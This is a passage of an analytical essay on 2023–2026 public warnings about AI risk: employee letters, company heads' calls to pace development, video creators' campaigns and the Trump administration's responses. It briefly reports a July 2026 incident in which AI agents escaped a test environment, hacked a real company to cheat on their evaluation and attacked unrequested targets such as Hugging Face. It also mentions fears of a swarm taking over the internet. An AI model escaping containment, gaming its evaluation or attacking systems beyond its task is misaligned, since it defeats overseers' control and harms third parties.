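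*1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) cites NBC News's observation that the signatories were not yet asking anybody to slow down, and also mentions coverage by Bloomberg and Reuters. The article appeared in TNW, which had treated Grimes as an oddity in 2023 but this time told its readers that "the names are the story". The signatories included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Anca Dragan, Google's head of AI safety. Few people outside the industry would recognise either name, so technology reporters evidently don't need a celebrity to find a list newsworthy.

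John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination. The organisers of the mixed lists had given the same reason for publishing theirs. Leo Gao of OpenAI, who had signed the superintelligence statement in 2025, also signed this one.

Signing was much safer in 2026 than when Gao signed in 2025, because the request was milder, Amodei signed it, and both Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed the letter. This makes it harder to see Gao as an early mover in Granovetter's threshold model, even though more than a thousand colleagues followed a year later. Employees who sign something their boss has signed give weaker evidence of conviction than Gao did. Even so, 1,386 people at the companies building these systems should know far more about them than any actor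 does.

In early August, about a week after the letter, the US government began a voluntary security review of advanced models before their release, according to AFP's *Anthropic boss calls for AI slowdown, Altman and Musk agree*. The letter probably wasn't the cause, since Garekar reports that Trump had already signed an order in June that let companies decide whether the government should review their models. Reviewing American models one at a time also falls far short of an international effort to pace the development of all advanced models.

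### Unions and video creators

*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (March 2026), which calls for humans to stay in charge of AI, lists organisations rather than celebrities at the top of its page. The 42 listed there range from the Progressive Democrats of America to the Congress of Christian Leaders. They include the Future of Life Institute and SAG-AFTRA, the screen actors' union that had backed California's SB 1047.

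SAG-AFTRA represents its members, so it is less open than Bono to the complaint that nobody chose it to speak for them. It can also keep lobbying after newspapers stop covering the issue. But people expect a union to defend jobs, so a sceptic can attribute its endorsement to self-interest more easily than Stephen Fry's. Entertainment pages also seem unlikely to cover a list of 42 organisations.

Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI* takes nearly the opposite approach. Its leading signatories are online video creators, who call for "a global slowdown through international agreements" and invite the public to sign as well. Mark Rober has 83.1 million subscribers and the science channel Kurzgesagt has 25.6 million. The creators claim more than 300 million subscribers altogether, but this total counts someone who follows ten of the channels ten times.

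The creators have more of a plan than the organisers of the 2025 statement had. They want governments to track the specialised chips used for advanced AI, much as they track the ingredients of nuclear weapons. America, China and other major countries would agree to slow down together, and a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency would check that they did.

Their reasons vary as much as the artists' did in 2025. The creator of Joseph's Machines was worried by an incident in July 2026, when AI models escaped from a test environment and hacked a real company to cheat on their evaluation. Lindsay Nikole signed to protect the environment and was concerned about critical thinking and creativity, while Jenny Hoyos wanted to fight misinformation. A global slowdown directly addresses the worry about incidents like the one in July, but companies could keep producing misinformation with their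 existing models.

Team Human also asks for each signatory's postcode so it can send the signature to that person's representative. This is a sensible use of fame, because a member of Congress can easily ignore a YouTube star from another state but has more reason to listen to 5,000 constituents who signed because of the star.

### The company heads in September 2026

Within nine hours on Saturday 12 September 2026, leading figures from four AI companies backed a slowdown. Berkowitz gives the times, and AFP reports what Amodei and Altman promised.

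| Who and when (US Eastern time) | What he wrote | What he promised |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic, 10 a.m. | "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" | Outside evaluators with the access of employees |
| Elon Musk, xAI, about 11 a.m. | "Dario is right" | Nothing specific |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI, 12.30 p.m. | "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier" | Similar outside oversight |
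| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind, 7 p.m. | Amodei's essay "points towards the right path forward" | Nothing specific. He thought the details needed work |

Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind about speed. The first was that progress had accelerated sharply since the summer because AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI. The second was the July incident, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, including Hugging Face, a site where developers share code. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. Besides evaluators, he wanted companies in democracies to agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and governments to seek a wider agreement with countries such as China.

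None of the four proposed stopping AI development. Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", and ABC News quotes Altman as saying progress should be "slower than it otherwise could be". Fight for the Future's *don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026) therefore wrongly describes the company heads as calling for a "pause".

Team Human is more accurate in writing that the heads of all four leading AI companies want a slowdown, although Hassabis chairs Google DeepMind and doesn't run Google. The creators and Amodei differ over what should happen if China won't cooperate. Amodei would then slow American companies only as far as their lead over Chinese projects allowed.

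Other industry leaders disagreed. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta opposed a coordinated slowdown, and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia called the risks overblown.

The company heads got plenty of coverage without help from artists, even in the entertainment press. *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* (Murphy, 2026) ran in TheWrap, which had reported on Joseph Gordon-Levitt's video a year earlier. The headline puts Altman and Musk ahead of Amodei, who wrote the essay but is less famous.

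On 13 September, President Trump told reporters that "negative forces" were "bringing up things that won't happen" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). The next day he called the concerns "a hoax". According to CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders*, he thought all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT".

Trump and his former AI czar, David Sacks, distrusted the company heads for opposite reasons. Trump doubted them because they seemed to be acting against their own interests, and asked when business leaders had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. Sacks thought regulation would benefit them by holding back newer rivals. He also suspected that they feared lawsuits if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack.

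On 29 September Trump invited the companies to the White House. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) reported in *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as he gathers with tech executives* that he and the executives signed a voluntary accord on internal and external reviews of AI. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia joined. Basu describes the accord as a one-page document with "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators. Trump considered it "morally binding", while Amodei called it only "a start".

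The accord gave Amodei a voluntary version of the easiest part of his plan. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) also welcomed a new US–China hotline for reporting AI incidents and proposed legislation that would include limits on how fast AI could improve itself.

His essay may have helped bring about the accord, but Basu presents the accord as Washington's response to a series of AI safety failures. The government had taken its toughest step of the year in June, when it banned two of Anthropic's models for a couple of weeks because it feared that users could get round their cybersecurity safeguards. Garekar notes that it had to use export-control law to do this. Officials can evidently act quickly on a specific security threat, with or without a letter calling for action.

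### Comparing the responses

The table covers the six warnings led by individuals and leaves out the declaration by organisations.

| Warning | Main signatories | Demand | Coverage | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Researchers, Musk and others | A halt of at least six months to training the most powerful systems | Wide, with reports of fake names | The companies did not pause |
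| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Researchers, company heads and a few artists | Make the risk a global priority | Headlines mostly about industry leaders and experts | Sympathetic comments from London and Washington |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Researchers, artists, royals and commentators | A conditional prohibition | Headlines often led with Prince Harry | A White House adviser dismissed it, and company heads did not sign |
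| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | AI company staff | American support for tools to slow AI | Bloomberg, Reuters, NBC News and TNW | Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it |
| Company heads' calls, September 2026 | Amodei, Musk, Altman and Hassabis | Slower progress and more oversight | News agencies, political and entertainment outlets | Trump called the concerns a hoax, then signed a voluntary accord |
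| Team Human, 2026 | Online video creators | A global slowdown by international agreement | The creators have large audiences of their own | Delivery to lawmakers planned for autumn 2026 |

Responses tracked what each statement asked for more closely than who signed it. Officials and companies were friendliest to the extinction statement, which had a mixed list of signatories and asked for the risk to be made a priority, and to the staff letter, which came from a single group and asked for tools that might be used later. The pause letter and the superintelligence statement demanded far more of companies, and company heads rejected both. When Amodei asked for several things in September, the White House backed the least demanding one and left it voluntary.

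This pattern comes from only six cases and doesn't prove that the signatories made no difference, because any two of the cases differ in more than who signed. The extinction statement and the staff letter, for instance, came out three years apart, under different presidents. In that time, AI went from systems that Amodei thought too weak to be worth pausing to agents that hacked a company without being instructed to.

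Public opinion had also moved. Berkowitz describes a public that disliked data centres and was panicking about doom, and legislators who had noticed that they could win votes by responding. A letter from six pop singers might have been better received in September 2026 than one from six Nobel laureates in March 2023. Team Human cites a 2026 poll in which 68% backed a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence. The nearest equivalent in the Future of Life Institute's 2025 poll was 64%, but the questions were too different for the gap to measure a change.

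The comparison also favours company heads, because they could grant part of their own request. Amodei asked for outside evaluators and promised in the same essay to let them into Anthropic. Natasha Lyonne does not run an AI company, so she could not make a similar promise, however much her signature persuaded others.

The warnings also draw on each other. Amodei's essay takes its title from the staff letter, and Team Human cites the staff, the company heads and the 2025 statement to support its own warning. If lawmakers eventually agree to a slowdown, it will be almost impossible to tell how much each warning contributed.

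The record is more useful for testing the narrower claim that governments would have listened if celebrities had stayed away. The White House rejected the 2025 statement, whose signatories included a prince and pop stars. By September 2026, more than a thousand employees and the heads of the leading companies had given the warning, and the president still called it a hoax. Celebrities may have done some harm in 2025, but their absence later didn't win over the same administration.

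### What famous names still add

An artist's name has less news value once company heads are issuing the warning. Suppose a singer's video reaches 10 million adults. She would bring the warning to 8 million new people if 20% of them had already heard it from scientists, but to only 3 million if 70% had already heard it from Altman and Musk. Creators may still do better, because many of their subscribers probably don't follow the news closely, but they too would reach fewer new people once company heads had issued the warning.

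Famous names also add less evidence about the danger than before. An actor who signed in 2025 could at least tell people that scientists were worried, but in 2026 anyone could read that from the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

Artists are more independent than company heads. Kate Bush, for example, isn't selling an AI model, so nobody can accuse her of hyping one. Fight for the Future's director, Evan Greer, said that nobody could really trust anything "these self-interested billionaires" said, but that people should still believe them about the danger. She wanted lawmakers to listen to independent experts, researchers, civil society and the communities most affected. Bush is not an expert, so going by Greer's list, an organiser who wants independent voices has more reason to approach a university professor than a singer.

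Company heads can't consent on the public's behalf. Amodei himself wrote that society "must have a say in how this technology is used". Creators help give society that say when they persuade followers to write to their representatives, and they are probably better at this than Amodei would be.

Artists and creators can also ask for things that company heads won't. In November, Amodei still thought that pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable", although he said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. An employee like Gao can also publicly support a prohibition, but an actor can do so without risking a job at an AI company.
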